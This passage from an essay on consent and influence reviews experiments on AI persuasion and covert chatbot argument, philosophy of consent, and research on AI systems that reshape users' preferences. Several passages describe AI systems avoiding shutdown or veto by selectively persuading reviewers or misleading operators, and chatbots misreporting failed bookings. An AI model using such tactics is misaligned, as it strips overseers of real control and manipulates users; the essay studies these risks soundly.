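| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Reading one-sided cards changed many people's minds without any AI. On supplements, the AI system did no better than the cards unless it was instructed to manipulate. The large effect on investments involved two invented funds, so nobody can have had firm views about them. People's actions also changed less than their opinions. On public policy, 34% of those who read the cards were willing to sign a petition for the favoured side, compared with 39% and 40% in the two groups that talked to the AI system. The supplement conversations had no detectable effect on what people did.

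In the policy conversations, 30% of the AI system's replies contained a recognisably manipulative move when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 9% when it was not. The system was about equally persuasive in both cases. Counting such moves would therefore be a poor way to measure how much influence a system has.

Warning people about manipulation as it happens can help a good deal. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent that was trying to push them towards a negative belief, and on average they moved 15.3 points out of 100 in that direction. Those who saw manipulation flagged in the chat window as it happened moved 3.3 points. Such warnings protect a person who might refuse only as long as the persuader does not control the warnings.

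### Persuasion under cover

All these participants had agreed to discuss the subject on which someone wanted to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied an AI system that had to wait for a chance to raise the subject. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

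The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, these shifts would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert argument's effect on the ballot question is too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points).

One reason the effect was small is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen a topic with many natural openings, paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added features that steered them towards economic news, yet 40% of the group never met the argument. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect among those who did meet the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people with more openings for it heard it more often without shifting their views further.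 A passing mention in a conversation about household budgets apparently influences people much less than a sustained argument. Even so, participants were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it.

These results count against the fear that a company could quietly shift a nation's politics by altering its chatbot's instructions. They are less reassuring about an AI system that informs the people who can refuse it. A system that summarises test results for the engineers who decide whether to keep it running does not have to wait for the subject to come up. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues, run before the main study, is closer to that case. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The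 favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about half as much as the open argument about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

### From a changed opinion to a permission

None of this shows that an AI system could reliably overcome a determined refusal. The participants were giving opinions on public policy or deciding what to do with a pound or two. They had not refused anything, and nothing they valued depended on holding out. An engineer who has decided to shut a system down has reasons, colleagues to consult and often a duty not to be persuaded to change her mind, and she can close the chat window. Even without those advantages, about half the opponents in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not switch sides. Velez and colleagues found that their open argument had, if anything, less effect on people with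 stronger views, though that result depends on how they analysed the data.

A direct test would ask people for a decision that mattered to them and record the reasons of those who firmly refused. It would then have some of them talk to an AI system, have someone simply ask the others again, and compare the two groups. But Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because inflicting real harm on participants would be ethically indefensible, so evidence about serious refusals may stay scarce.

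A system may not need to persuade every individual reliably, however. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 48% chance of winning over each of three opposed reviewers, independently of the others. It would get permission 86% of the time if any one reviewer could grant it, but only 11% of the time if all three had to agree. Reviewers who hear the same arguments will not respond independently, so the true gap would be narrower, but a system that may choose whom to ask still has an advantage. The chatbot that singled out the susceptible 2% of therapy clients had learned to make this kind of choice.

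A system can also avoid a veto or shutdown without changing anyone's mind, because people object only to what they know about. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues were free to reject every one, but they approved more faulty programs after the training than before. The simulated traveller with the failed booking was also free to complain, but the chatbot had told her that her trip was booked.

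## When influence makes consent invalid

Medicine and law have long held that agreement obtained by lying is not valid consent. A surgeon who persuades a patient to have an operation by lying about its risks does not have permission to operate, even if the patient signed the form. The repair that denies premise 1 is to read every consent requirement this way, so that only valid consent lifts the prohibition.

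### Competence, information and voluntariness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid if she is competent to decide, knows enough about the treatment and agrees voluntarily. The competence condition means that a surgeon cannot get valid consent by waiting until a sedative makes a patient willing to sign anything. But he might still gain from sedating her, because other people may make certain decisions for a person who is not competent, as Bromwich and Millum (2026) note in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*. If she keeps refusing, he could sedate her and ask her brother, who might agree. The competence condition therefore needs a further rule that nobody may take advantage of an incapacity they have caused.

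Bromwich and Millum's earlier *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018) explains how threats and lies make consent invalid. In its example, Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. In one version, she threatens to post intimate pictures of him online unless he pays. She has no right to make this threat, and it is strong enough to determine what he does. A threat to stroke his hair presumably would not be. In the other version, she knows that he worries about refugees, so she says she is collecting for a children's charity and keeps the money. She knows he would refuse if he knew where it was going. Like the threat, the lie controls his decision, and she has no right to tell it.

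Ignorance alone does not make consent invalid. In an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty holds that people permit only what they would still accept if they knew all about it, so he thinks Courtney's consent is invalid and Candace merely has an excuse for storing the skis there. Bromwich and Millum think the consent is valid, because Candace knew no more than Courtney and so could not control her by hiding anything. They hold that deception invalidates consent when it hides a fact that the deceiver has reason to think would decide whether the other person consents.

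The more the powerful party knows about the person who may refuse, the greater its duties to her. A surgeon who has treated a patient for years knows which side effect would make her refuse, while one who met her that morning may not. If the surgeon who knows doesn't mention that side effect, he controls her decision.

These conditions still permit a good deal of influence. The prosecutor in the persuasion model threatens nobody and hides nothing, because he reports the full result of the test he chose. A duty to disclose what he knows would not require him to find out more. The superintendent who proposes a budget of 80 when the fallback is 20 does not lie to the voter or threaten him either. Both obtain agreement that is valid by the usual standards.

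### Professor Beth

When Dashawn hands over the money, he is not doing what he wants with it. But a person's agreement may express exactly what she wants and still be suspect if somebody else decided what she would want. The best-known example is professor Beth, from Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). As Gorin (2014) retells it in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Beth's dean wishes that she worked harder. He hires psychologists who find out what drives her and then brainwash her, replacing the values that kept her from her work with those of a highly motivated scholar.

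Suppose the dean now asks Beth to give up her summers for a research project. She understands what this involves, nobody has threatened her or lied to her, and she agrees enthusiastically. A colleague who has loved the work since graduate school might agree for the same reasons and in the same words. If the colleague's consent is valid and Beth's is not, the difference must lie in their pasts.

Some philosophers deny that a person's freedom depends on how she came to have her desires. They treat freedom as what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a snapshot property, like an object's weight or shape. In Harry Frankfurt's influential theory of this sort, freedom depends on whether a person endorses her own desires, and after the brainwashing Beth presumably does.

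Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that such inner harmony can be a bad sign. He describes a woman in a very conservative society where wives go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement, is glad that she prefers it, and has no desire to rebel. On Frankfurt's theory, her autonomy is unimpaired, but Enoch considers her less autonomous than a woman who resents the custom, because the oppression has been so complete.

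Even if history matters, Beth's case does not show which histories matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement that brainwashing threatens self-government, but no agreement about why. Everyday influence rarely looks like brainwashing, and the same encyclopedia's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that few philosophers have examined how the wholesale reprogramming of a mind relates to ordinary flattery or guilt trips.

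### Enoch on adaptive preferences

Enoch separates two values that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation is having one's own deep commitments settle it. If a government imposes a policy on a citizen who would have chosen it anyway, it infringes her sovereignty, but the policy still accords with her commitments. Beth's situation is the reverse, because nobody overrules her but the dean is responsible for the commitments she acts on.

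Beth's case is an extreme form of a problem that philosophers usually discuss as adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limited options or unjust pressure. The standard example is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them. Enoch adds a teenager who longs to be a composer, discovers that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy. Her preference is adaptive only if she would now choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. If she still ranks composing first and merely picks philosophy over law, she has changed her plans but not her preferences.

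Many people who seem content with bad treatment may still be choosing autonomously. John Stuart Mill opposed forcible interference with polygamy among the Mormons because the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch points out that a woman may become a man's third wife because her community offers her nothing better. The choice may then be entirely her own, and taking the option away would insult her on top of the harm she already suffers from having so few. But although she agreed to this marriage over no marriage, she did not agree to having only those two options. Similarly, when a voter accepts a budget of 80 because the alternative is 20, his vote does not justify the superintendent's power to rule out 50.

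Enoch proposes that preferences that really have adapted are less than fully autonomous if an injustice towards the person shaped them in the appropriate way. Nobody wronged the fox, so his new preference does not have this defect. It would have the defect if the grapes had been his and Aesop had put them out of reach for the sake of the fable. The hungry woman's preference has the defect because the society that produced it routinely violates her rights.

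The content of a preference does not matter on this test. Enoch sees no failure of autonomy in a woman who goes hungry for her husband out of love, in a society that does not expect such sacrifices. If someone uses unjust means to turn a person's bad preferences into good ones, the good ones still fall short of autonomy. This explains what is wrong in Beth's case better than any objection to her new values, since there is nothing wrong with being industrious.

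The words "in the appropriate way" leave something unexplained. A man whose kidnapper locks him up for years with a piano, and who keeps playing after his release, seems to love the piano as much as anyone does. Enoch agrees, but admits he cannot say exactly what distinguishes this man from the hungry woman. Enoch adds that autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed to the preference. A person can also make a preference shaped by injustice her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and still endorsing it.

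The consequences for consent extend beyond the wrongdoer. If someone lied to the young composer about her talent and she then lets a neighbour take her instruments, her permission may lack its full force even though the neighbour knew nothing of the lie. Enoch is cautious about what others should do in such cases. A defect in someone's consent removes one objection to interfering with her, but it does not provide a reason to interfere. Her sovereignty is still an objection, so a woman who says that her marriage is her own business still has a strong claim to the final say on it.

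### Does the test condemn too much?

All preferences have outside causes. People get their language, tastes and ideals from others, so a test that ruled out every outside influence would leave no valid consent. Enoch avoids this by ruling out only unjust causes. But according to some theories, injustice is nearly everywhere, which would mean that few people have many fully autonomous preferences. He replies that this would be a sad truth about politics, or perhaps about the human condition, not a fault in his account.

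That reply is reasonable if the aim is to judge how well people's lives are going. It is less helpful to a surgeon who must decide whether a patient's consent permits her to operate. If nearly every patient's consent is slightly defective, she needs a threshold beyond which a defect makes consent invalid, and a scale alone does not provide one.

Some preferences with unjust origins also seem entirely autonomous. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) describes a gay man in a violently homophobic society who likes to solve his problems alone. He cannot stop the street attacks or the police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years the shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed without the group. Oppression produced this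 preference directly, whereas the kidnapped man had access to a piano by coincidence. Enoch could answer that the activist has made the preference his own, but then Enoch's view depends heavily on an exception that he leaves largely unexplained.

Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. In a society where the roles open to women involve caring for others and those open to men reward self-interest, the women might grow up moderately altruistic and the men moderately selfish, and everyone might get the life they want. Whether this society is unjust depends partly on whether those preferences are defective, because a society that gives people what they really want seems to do them little wrong. But on Enoch's account, whether the preferences are defective depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew thinks there may be no answer, not just one that is hard to discover.

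Enoch anticipated part of this. He requires that the injustice be distinct from the damage to autonomy it is supposed to explain, and he expects clear injustices to settle most cases. This works for Beth, because the psychologists wronged her by treating her without permission, before her new values took hold. But it does not work for a patient and skilful influencer, who would shape people gently and then give them what they have come to want.

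One of the talks in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* suggests a way to object to such a party. It draws on republicanism, the tradition that opposes domination, meaning subjection to someone else's unchecked power. The speaker uses "second-order" domination to describe some social groups having disproportionate influence over how adaptive preferences form, and compares these groups to a benevolent monarch who stops her subjects from dominating one another but dominates them all herself. If disproportionate influence is itself the injustice, we can avoid the circle because we don't have to find a separate injustice first. The difficulty is then deciding which influence is disproportionate, since parents have enormous influence over what their children come to want and most people do not think this invalidates the children's later choices.

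### The ornament, the surgery and the second child

Pettigrew still thinks that unjust social pressure is what makes these cases troubling, but he now also asks how the pressure worked. He proposed this in an essay for the Blog of the APA, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*. A longer paper of the same title (2026) sorts a range of mechanisms by whether they can produce preferences that support effective consent.

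In Pettigrew's first example, a guest admires an ornament and the host offers it as a gift. The host always wants other people to have what they want, because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. Truly wanting what the family demanded was safer than pretending, since a child who pretends may slip up. She endorses her generosity on reflection. Pettigrew still thinks the guest does something wrong by taking the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than if she had never offered it.

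The second example is a patient who chooses an experimental operation that may cure him or kill him. Without it he will become too ill to work. He grew up in a society whose films, schools and politicians taught that only productive lives have value. He came to believe this as a fact, and it shaped his preferences. Pettigrew thinks that here too the consent is less than fully effective, and that a surgeon who goes ahead does not act well.

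Then there is Holt, who never wanted children but has one to escape the stigma and penalties that their society imposes on the childless, and the pressure from a partner. Looking after the child changes Holt. Games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, even though the preference behind it would never have existed without the unjust pressure. (The first agreement is another matter. Holt gave it to avoid penalties, and a later change of heart does not make an earlier decision any freer.)

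Pettigrew thinks the mechanisms differ in how much room they leave for the person's own agency. Punishing a child for wanting the wrong things leaves her little room to decide what to want. The patient had room to think about the value of work, but his society withheld the resources he needed, such as other ways of seeing a life without work. The pressure on Holt forced them to spend a long time with a child, but then left them to make up their own mind.

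This accounts for both the activist, who came to value collective work by doing it, and Beth, who had no part in choosing her new values. It also better answers the objection that every preference has outside causes, because some causes leave people much more able to judge for themselves than others do.

It has more trouble with a party that can predict people. Suppose Holt's partner had known that six months with a baby would change Holt's mind. Holt would have had just as much room to reflect, but the partner would have chosen the result by choosing the experience. Kumar's babysitter does the same on a small scale when she sets out the paints. A drinks company that supplies school canteens likewise gives pupils long contact with its products and lets them decide whether they like the drinks. Pettigrew could reply that the company's foresight does not reduce the pupils' agency. That is plausible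 for soft drinks, but if it holds generally, a party that understands people well enough can obtain fully effective consent to many things they would once have refused.

### Who judges whether consent is valid

Whatever the right test is, the person who wants the permission is often the one who has to apply it. Bromwich and Millum note that a doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury must check that he can make decisions before accepting his agreement to a risky treatment. This works because the doctor did not cause the injury and can see the confusion. If the dean checked Beth's consent, he would find a competent, well-informed and enthusiastic professor. If he asked her whether the decision was really her own, she would say yes, because his psychologists had made sure she would. An AI system that briefs its operators and then assesses whether they understood has a similar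 problem even if it is honest, since it will probably overlook the same things in the assessment as it did in the briefing.

An outsider is better placed to judge whether influence made consent invalid. Dashawn can sue Yadira, and a court may also set aside some agreements for undue influence. But courts see only a small share of agreements, usually after the harm is done. Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that American law has come to rely more on consent while doubts have grown about whether consent can support that reliance.

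The outsider also has to be free of the same influence. In Pettigrew's second example, the nurses and the hospital's ethics committee presumably grew up with the same films and lessons as the patient, so his willingness to risk death rather than stop working may seem sensible to them.

A validity test gives no protection when the right to refuse is a veto or a shutdown button, because the powerful party does not need consent to act. If a misleading report keeps the operators from pressing the button, they have not consented to anything, so there is no consent to declare invalid.

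Testing refusals in the same way as agreements would be dangerous, because a party that wanted to go ahead could dismiss any refusal as ignorant or as the product of a bad upbringing. Medical practice mostly avoids this by treating refusals differently from agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the facts, when there is no time to correct him. Without the operation, he will be left with a moderate disability. His refusal is uninformed, but doctors still may not strap him down and operate. However, others may decide for a patient who lacks competence, so a doctor who faces a stubborn refusal has a motive to question the patient's competence.

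People with unusual preferences are most at risk from such tests. Many disabled people, for example, deny that their disability is a disadvantage. *Disability, rationality, and justice* describes the resulting dilemma. Routinely disbelieving members of a group that is already seldom listened to is itself an injustice. But people do adapt to deprivation and report that they are satisfied, so anyone who always takes them at their word will miss real wrongs.

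*Adaptive preferences in medicine* recommends looking at how a patient's outlook and circumstances shaped each other long before she met the doctor, instead of judging the preference in isolation. That might distinguish a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood out of conviction from one who refuses because she is afraid of losing her family. It might also mean questioning a seriously ill woman about her childhood and marriage before anyone accepts her answer. Enoch, whose own test depends on such facts, warns that discovering them may require doing something morally unacceptable.

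## Which judgement counts when a person has been changed

Investigating how a patient came to want something can intrude on her life and still be inconclusive. The repair that denies premise 2 avoids this investigation by giving priority to an earlier judgement. If someone refused before the powerful party influenced her and agreed afterwards, her refusal stands.

The repair assumes that the earlier answer should take priority over the later one. Doctors who treat people with electrical brain stimulation have had to consider whether it should, because switching the current on or off can sometimes change a patient's answer.

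### A choice made with the current off

In deep brain stimulation, a device in the chest sends current through electrodes in the brain. It relieves the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, but it can also change a patient's mood and judgement. The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues described a severe case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after a 62-year-old man received his electrodes, the stimulation was making him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood-stabilising drug did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. No setting gave him both a clear mind and the ability to move.

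The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, bedridden but clear-headed, or in a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent only then. He chose the ward and was legally committed there, in accordance with his wishes.

Under the competence condition, only the answer he gave without stimulation could authorise the treatment, because he could not give valid consent to anything while he was manic. That answer still counted even though he lost his competence as a result. Philosophers have disagreed about what the choice expressed. Richter (2026) reports in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that Kraemer thinks the choice had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, or being true to oneself, while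 Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds such readings somewhat speculative, because Kraemer's rests on a single patient's testimony. The doctors did not have to resolve the dispute, since he was entitled to choose for either reason.

The doctors had unusual power over who made the decision. If they had left the current on, the patient would have been incompetent to decide and somebody else would have had to choose for him. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that a patient can stop taking medication or ignore advice given in psychotherapy, but depends largely on a doctor for the settings of a stimulator.

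### Ruth's two answers

The Dutch patient was competent to decide in only one of his two states. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, also consider people who are competent in both states but choose differently in each. They distinguish threshold effects, which affect whether a patient is competent, from supra-threshold effects, which affect what a competent patient chooses.

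A stimulator can move a patient above or below the threshold for legal competence. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, who has epilepsy and needs her stimulator on to retain and weigh complicated information, because she has seizures without it. When a patient with a stimulator fails the legal test of competence, Meier and D'Sa recommend switching the device from on to off, or from off to on, at least once and testing again.

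Ruth, another imagined patient, passes the test whether her brain stimulator is on or off. She has the stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons can give her a stoma, an opening in the abdomen that would make her life more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or attempt a longer and riskier operation to remove the cancer. With the stimulator on, Ruth's mood is low. She fully understands both options, but finds the risks of the bigger operation unacceptable and the recovery more than she could bear. With the stimulator off, her mood improves and she feels more confident about managing the recovery.

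Nobody has lied to Ruth or threatened her, and she is competent both times, so the usual conditions for valid consent do not settle which of her answers counts. Meier and D'Sa set out five ways to proceed. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming that her stimulator is usually on, that it was on during her first consultation, and that she chose the stoma at that consultation and the bigger operation at the second.

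| Way to proceed | Result for Ruth | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer she gives in her usual state | Stoma | It may stop matching her wishes if her settings change after the operation |
| Follow her latest answer | Bigger operation | It is a snapshot, perhaps from a state in which she has spent only a few hours |
| Follow her earliest answer | Stoma | She had the least time and information, and the law does not let an earlier decision bind a competent patient |
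| Confront her with the reasons she gave in the other state | Uncertain | It takes a great deal of doctors' time, and she may still disagree with herself |
| Redesign the treatments until she gives the same answer in both states | A plan she accepts either way | No such plan may exist, and the search may leave her with only one plan to agree to |

To confront Ruth with her own reasons, the doctors would record them word for word, change the setting and wait for the effects of the old one to pass, which can take a few hours. They would then ask her again before showing her the earlier reasons. But she would always be reading them in one state or the other. If the doctors repeat the exercise in the opposite order and she still gives two answers, she has no neutral state in which to choose between them. Patients also often cannot tell which of their thoughts the current has affected, because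 its effects blend into reasoning that seems coherent to them.

Several of these rules also let somebody else choose the result. If the latest answer counts, whoever books the consultations can schedule the last one for when the person is in the state that gives the answer they want. They can do the same with the first consultation if the earliest answer counts. If the person's usual state counts, whoever programs the device from month to month can decide which state that is.

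Meier and D'Sa do not say which rule is best, because that would require a theory of what makes a preference a person's own. They think it is more urgent that doctors check at all whether a patient's answers differ with the device on and off, though a competent patient may refuse to have it switched. They also reject the assumption that Ruth's answer without the current must be the authentic one, because after years of use the stimulation may have become part of who she is. If they are right, being free of the influence is not enough to give a judgement priority.

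Such checks work only if somebody can remove the influence. The effects of electroconvulsive therapy last too long for a practical comparison, and those of psychosurgery are usually permanent. Nobody can remove the effects of persuasion at will either, though they may weaken with time. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI systems' effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again months later. A person who could wait that long before her refusal took effect would have something like Ruth's second consultation, but few patients or operators can wait that long.

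### Before, during and after

If somebody recorded a person's judgement before the influence, the powerful party cannot change that earlier judgement, which is a great advantage for a refusal-dependent constraint. But not every change is for the worse. The patient who refused surgery because he thought one anaesthetic in ten was fatal would be stuck with that refusal even after his surgeon had corrected him. And some people have no earlier judgement to return to. Pupils who grew up with a drinks company's products in the canteen never had a settled view of them for the company to alter.

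A person may also try to bind her later self. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, discusses Gerald Dworkin's suggestion that earlier consent overrides a later refusal if the person explicitly said that it should. Chwang doubts this. He describes someone who, while fully rational, asked doctors to end her life if she became mildly senile. She now is, and she no longer wants to die. It is hard to believe that her doctors may end her life because she foresaw that she would object.

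Medical law normally follows the patient's latest competent decision, often the one she holds when treatment begins. This rule respects the person who will undergo the operation, but it relies on the judgement that the surgeon has had the most opportunity to influence. The person may also have been in a better state to decide when she gave an earlier answer. In Chwang's example, a person says no while sober and yes the next day while drunk, just before the act.

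The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed following the person's most voluntary decision, whenever they made it, with earlier decisions perhaps breaking ties. This rule resolves the drunkard's case and supports what the Dutch doctors did. Chwang tests it on a creature that spends its life muddled and loves wearing its red hat. During five miraculous minutes of lucidity, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders that nobody ever let it wear the hat again. Chwang has no firm view on whether that decision should govern the rest of its life. The Dutch patient's decision is similar, since he made it in one state and would live with it in the other, but his doctors could turn the current down again and ask whether he still agreed.

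### Consent after the fact

Chwang thinks a judgement made after an act can permit it, even though it seems to come too late. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. An officer may seize him and pull him back. Chwang explains that this is permissible because the man will consent once he learns about the bridge.

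Consent given after the event is different from gratitude. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, the owner may be glad about the result and still demand compensation. Chwang takes consent to be not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated. A graduate student cited a draft of his in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for anyone to cite it, but he didn't mind, and he said so. He sees nothing mysterious about adopting that attitude after the event, and he thinks the same attitude gives consent its force beforehand.

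He argues that each objection to later consent applies to prior consent too. People may judge something too favourably in hindsight, but they may also do so in advance. The man on the bridge might die before he could consent, which seems to make the justification for the officer's action depend on luck. But a surgeon may also operate on a patient who has refused, because somebody falsified the evidence to show that she had agreed. If we excuse the surgeon because she reasonably believed the patient had consented, we should excuse the officer because he reasonably expected that the man would consent.

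Critics object that this would excuse a rapist who correctly expected his victim not to mind afterwards. Chwang suggests that if she would not mind, the act was arguably permissible, but he does not rely on this startling claim. He also replies that sex calls for a stricter rule, under which a refusal at the time outweighs consent given at any other time, and that this rule explains why a person who agreed yesterday may still refuse today. This is a good reason not to blame the timing of consent alone. It also means that a present refusal gives much less protection where the stricter rule does not apply.

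The most serious problem with relying on later consent is that a thorough enough change guarantees it. A scientist could brainwash passers-by into consenting to whatever he had done to them. Professor Beth, whom her dean's psychologists turned into a tireless scholar, would presumably approve of the change too. If later consent were enough, a manipulator who changed his victim completely would not have wronged her, while one who left her with some of her old values would have.

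Chwang replies that the opinion a person held before the brainwashing surely counts for more than the one she held afterwards. He acknowledges that this doesn't cover children raised in a cult, who never had an earlier opinion. For them, he says, we have to look at what caused the consent. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas the man on the bridge will use his own reason to decide whether he minds. Chwang leaves it to others to work out fully which causes are good and which are bad.

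On this reply, later consent can count only if we give up the idea that it can validate the change that produced it. Earlier opinions also cannot always take priority. Holt would once have refused a second child, yet Pettigrew considers Holt's later consent to one fully effective. The difference between Holt and Beth has to come from how their preferences formed, not from the order of their judgements.

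Chwang's comparison with the surgeon creates a further difficulty when the intervener is powerful. The officer at the bridge can only guess how the man will react, but a party that can reshape people can ensure the reaction it wants. If a reasonable expectation of later consent were enough, the parties with the most control over other people's minds would have the best grounds for acting without asking.

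Leentjens and colleagues face the same difficulty when they assess personality changes after brain stimulation. They point out that nearly everyone has to revise their self-image at some time, for example after a divorce or the death of a spouse, so such a change is not wrong in itself. They judge it by whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating. For someone whose compulsions had taken over her life, the change may well be liberating. But a manic patient may also feel liberated, and the stimulation that changed him may be causing that feeling.

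### Bob and the conspiracy theories

AI designers face the question of timing when they decide what a system should maximise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that aims at her future satisfaction may have caused this change by soothing her worries about her health, because she is easier to please when relaxed.

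Engineers commonly describe such tasks as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function R that scores every step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes.

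Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person may be in. A cognitive state θ covers preferences, beliefs, moods and whatever else affects how the person would score an action. There is now a reward function for each θ, and the transition rule covers the person as well as the world. It gives the probability of the next state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′ after an action a:

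T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A person in one cognitive state can also judge what happens to them in another. For example, someone who is sober can say what should happen when they are drunk. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores the conspiracy material at −100 and being left alone at +10, even for times when he would be a conspiracy theorist. The altered Bob scores the material at +100 and being left alone at −100.

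Write r(a, θ) for the score that Bob in state θ gives to action a. Over five steps, a system that uses his real-time preferences adds up

r(a₀, θ₀) + r(a₁, θ₁) + r(a₂, θ₂) + r(a₃, θ₃) + r(a₄, θ₄),

where each action is scored by the Bob who exists when the system takes it. A system that uses his initial preferences puts θ₀ in every term. If Bob starts with his original outlook and the system shows him conspiracy theories every time, the real-time total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, while the total by his initial preferences is 5 × (−100) = −500. The table adds the totals that the altered Bob would give.

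| Policy over five steps | Real-time preferences | Initial preferences | Altered preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy theories | 300 | −500 | 500 |
| Always do nothing | 50 | 50 | −500 |

The system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it goes by his real-time preferences, although he would hate the idea at the moment the change starts. Changing him scores 0 over two steps, against 20 for doing nothing, but 100 over three steps, against 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. A system that looks far enough ahead will make the change if it can keep the altered person even slightly more satisfied on average than the original one.

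A defender of real-time preferences could say that Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist, or that the scores are wrong. On the second view, if the change were terrible, the original Bob ought to score it at −1,000, so that his later contentment could not outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues answer that the altered Bob could raise his scores in return, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the two Bobs' scores together also assumes that they use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute even for ordinary changes of taste.

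### How initial preferences get locked in

Using Bob's initial preferences gives the intuitively right result as long as he starts with his original outlook. This is the formal counterpart of the repair that gives priority to an earlier judgement. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts interacting with him, those preferences imply that it should show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he then recovered his original outlook and asked it to stop, it would start changing him back.

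Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The system holds a person to the preferences it recorded, even if they would otherwise have outgrown them. A therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage a client's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them at the first session. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he will give the same answer.

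Lock-in also gives the powerful party a reason to time its request. A company that may rely for years on a customer's first answer does best to ask just after an advertising campaign.

Giving priority to a person's initial preferences does not always remove the reason to change that person, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek dreams of becoming a poet, although it would not make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to do it. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores every further step of it at −10. But his initial preferences rank being a poet highest, so an assistant that follows them makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. The assistant does not aim to make him unhappy, but it leaves his present complaints out of the total.

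### Eight ways to score a changing person

Real-time and initial preferences are two of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The table gives the main weakness of each objective and what the system should do with Bob under that objective.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | With Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
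| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence him | Ignores every objection the person has stopped holding |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keep him as he started | Lock-in, and misery like Derek's |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Do nothing | Cannot aim at improvement beyond that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Do nothing | Often allows little beyond inaction |
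| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Leave the original Bob alone, but keep influencing the altered one | Still rewards some influence, and makes the system less capable |
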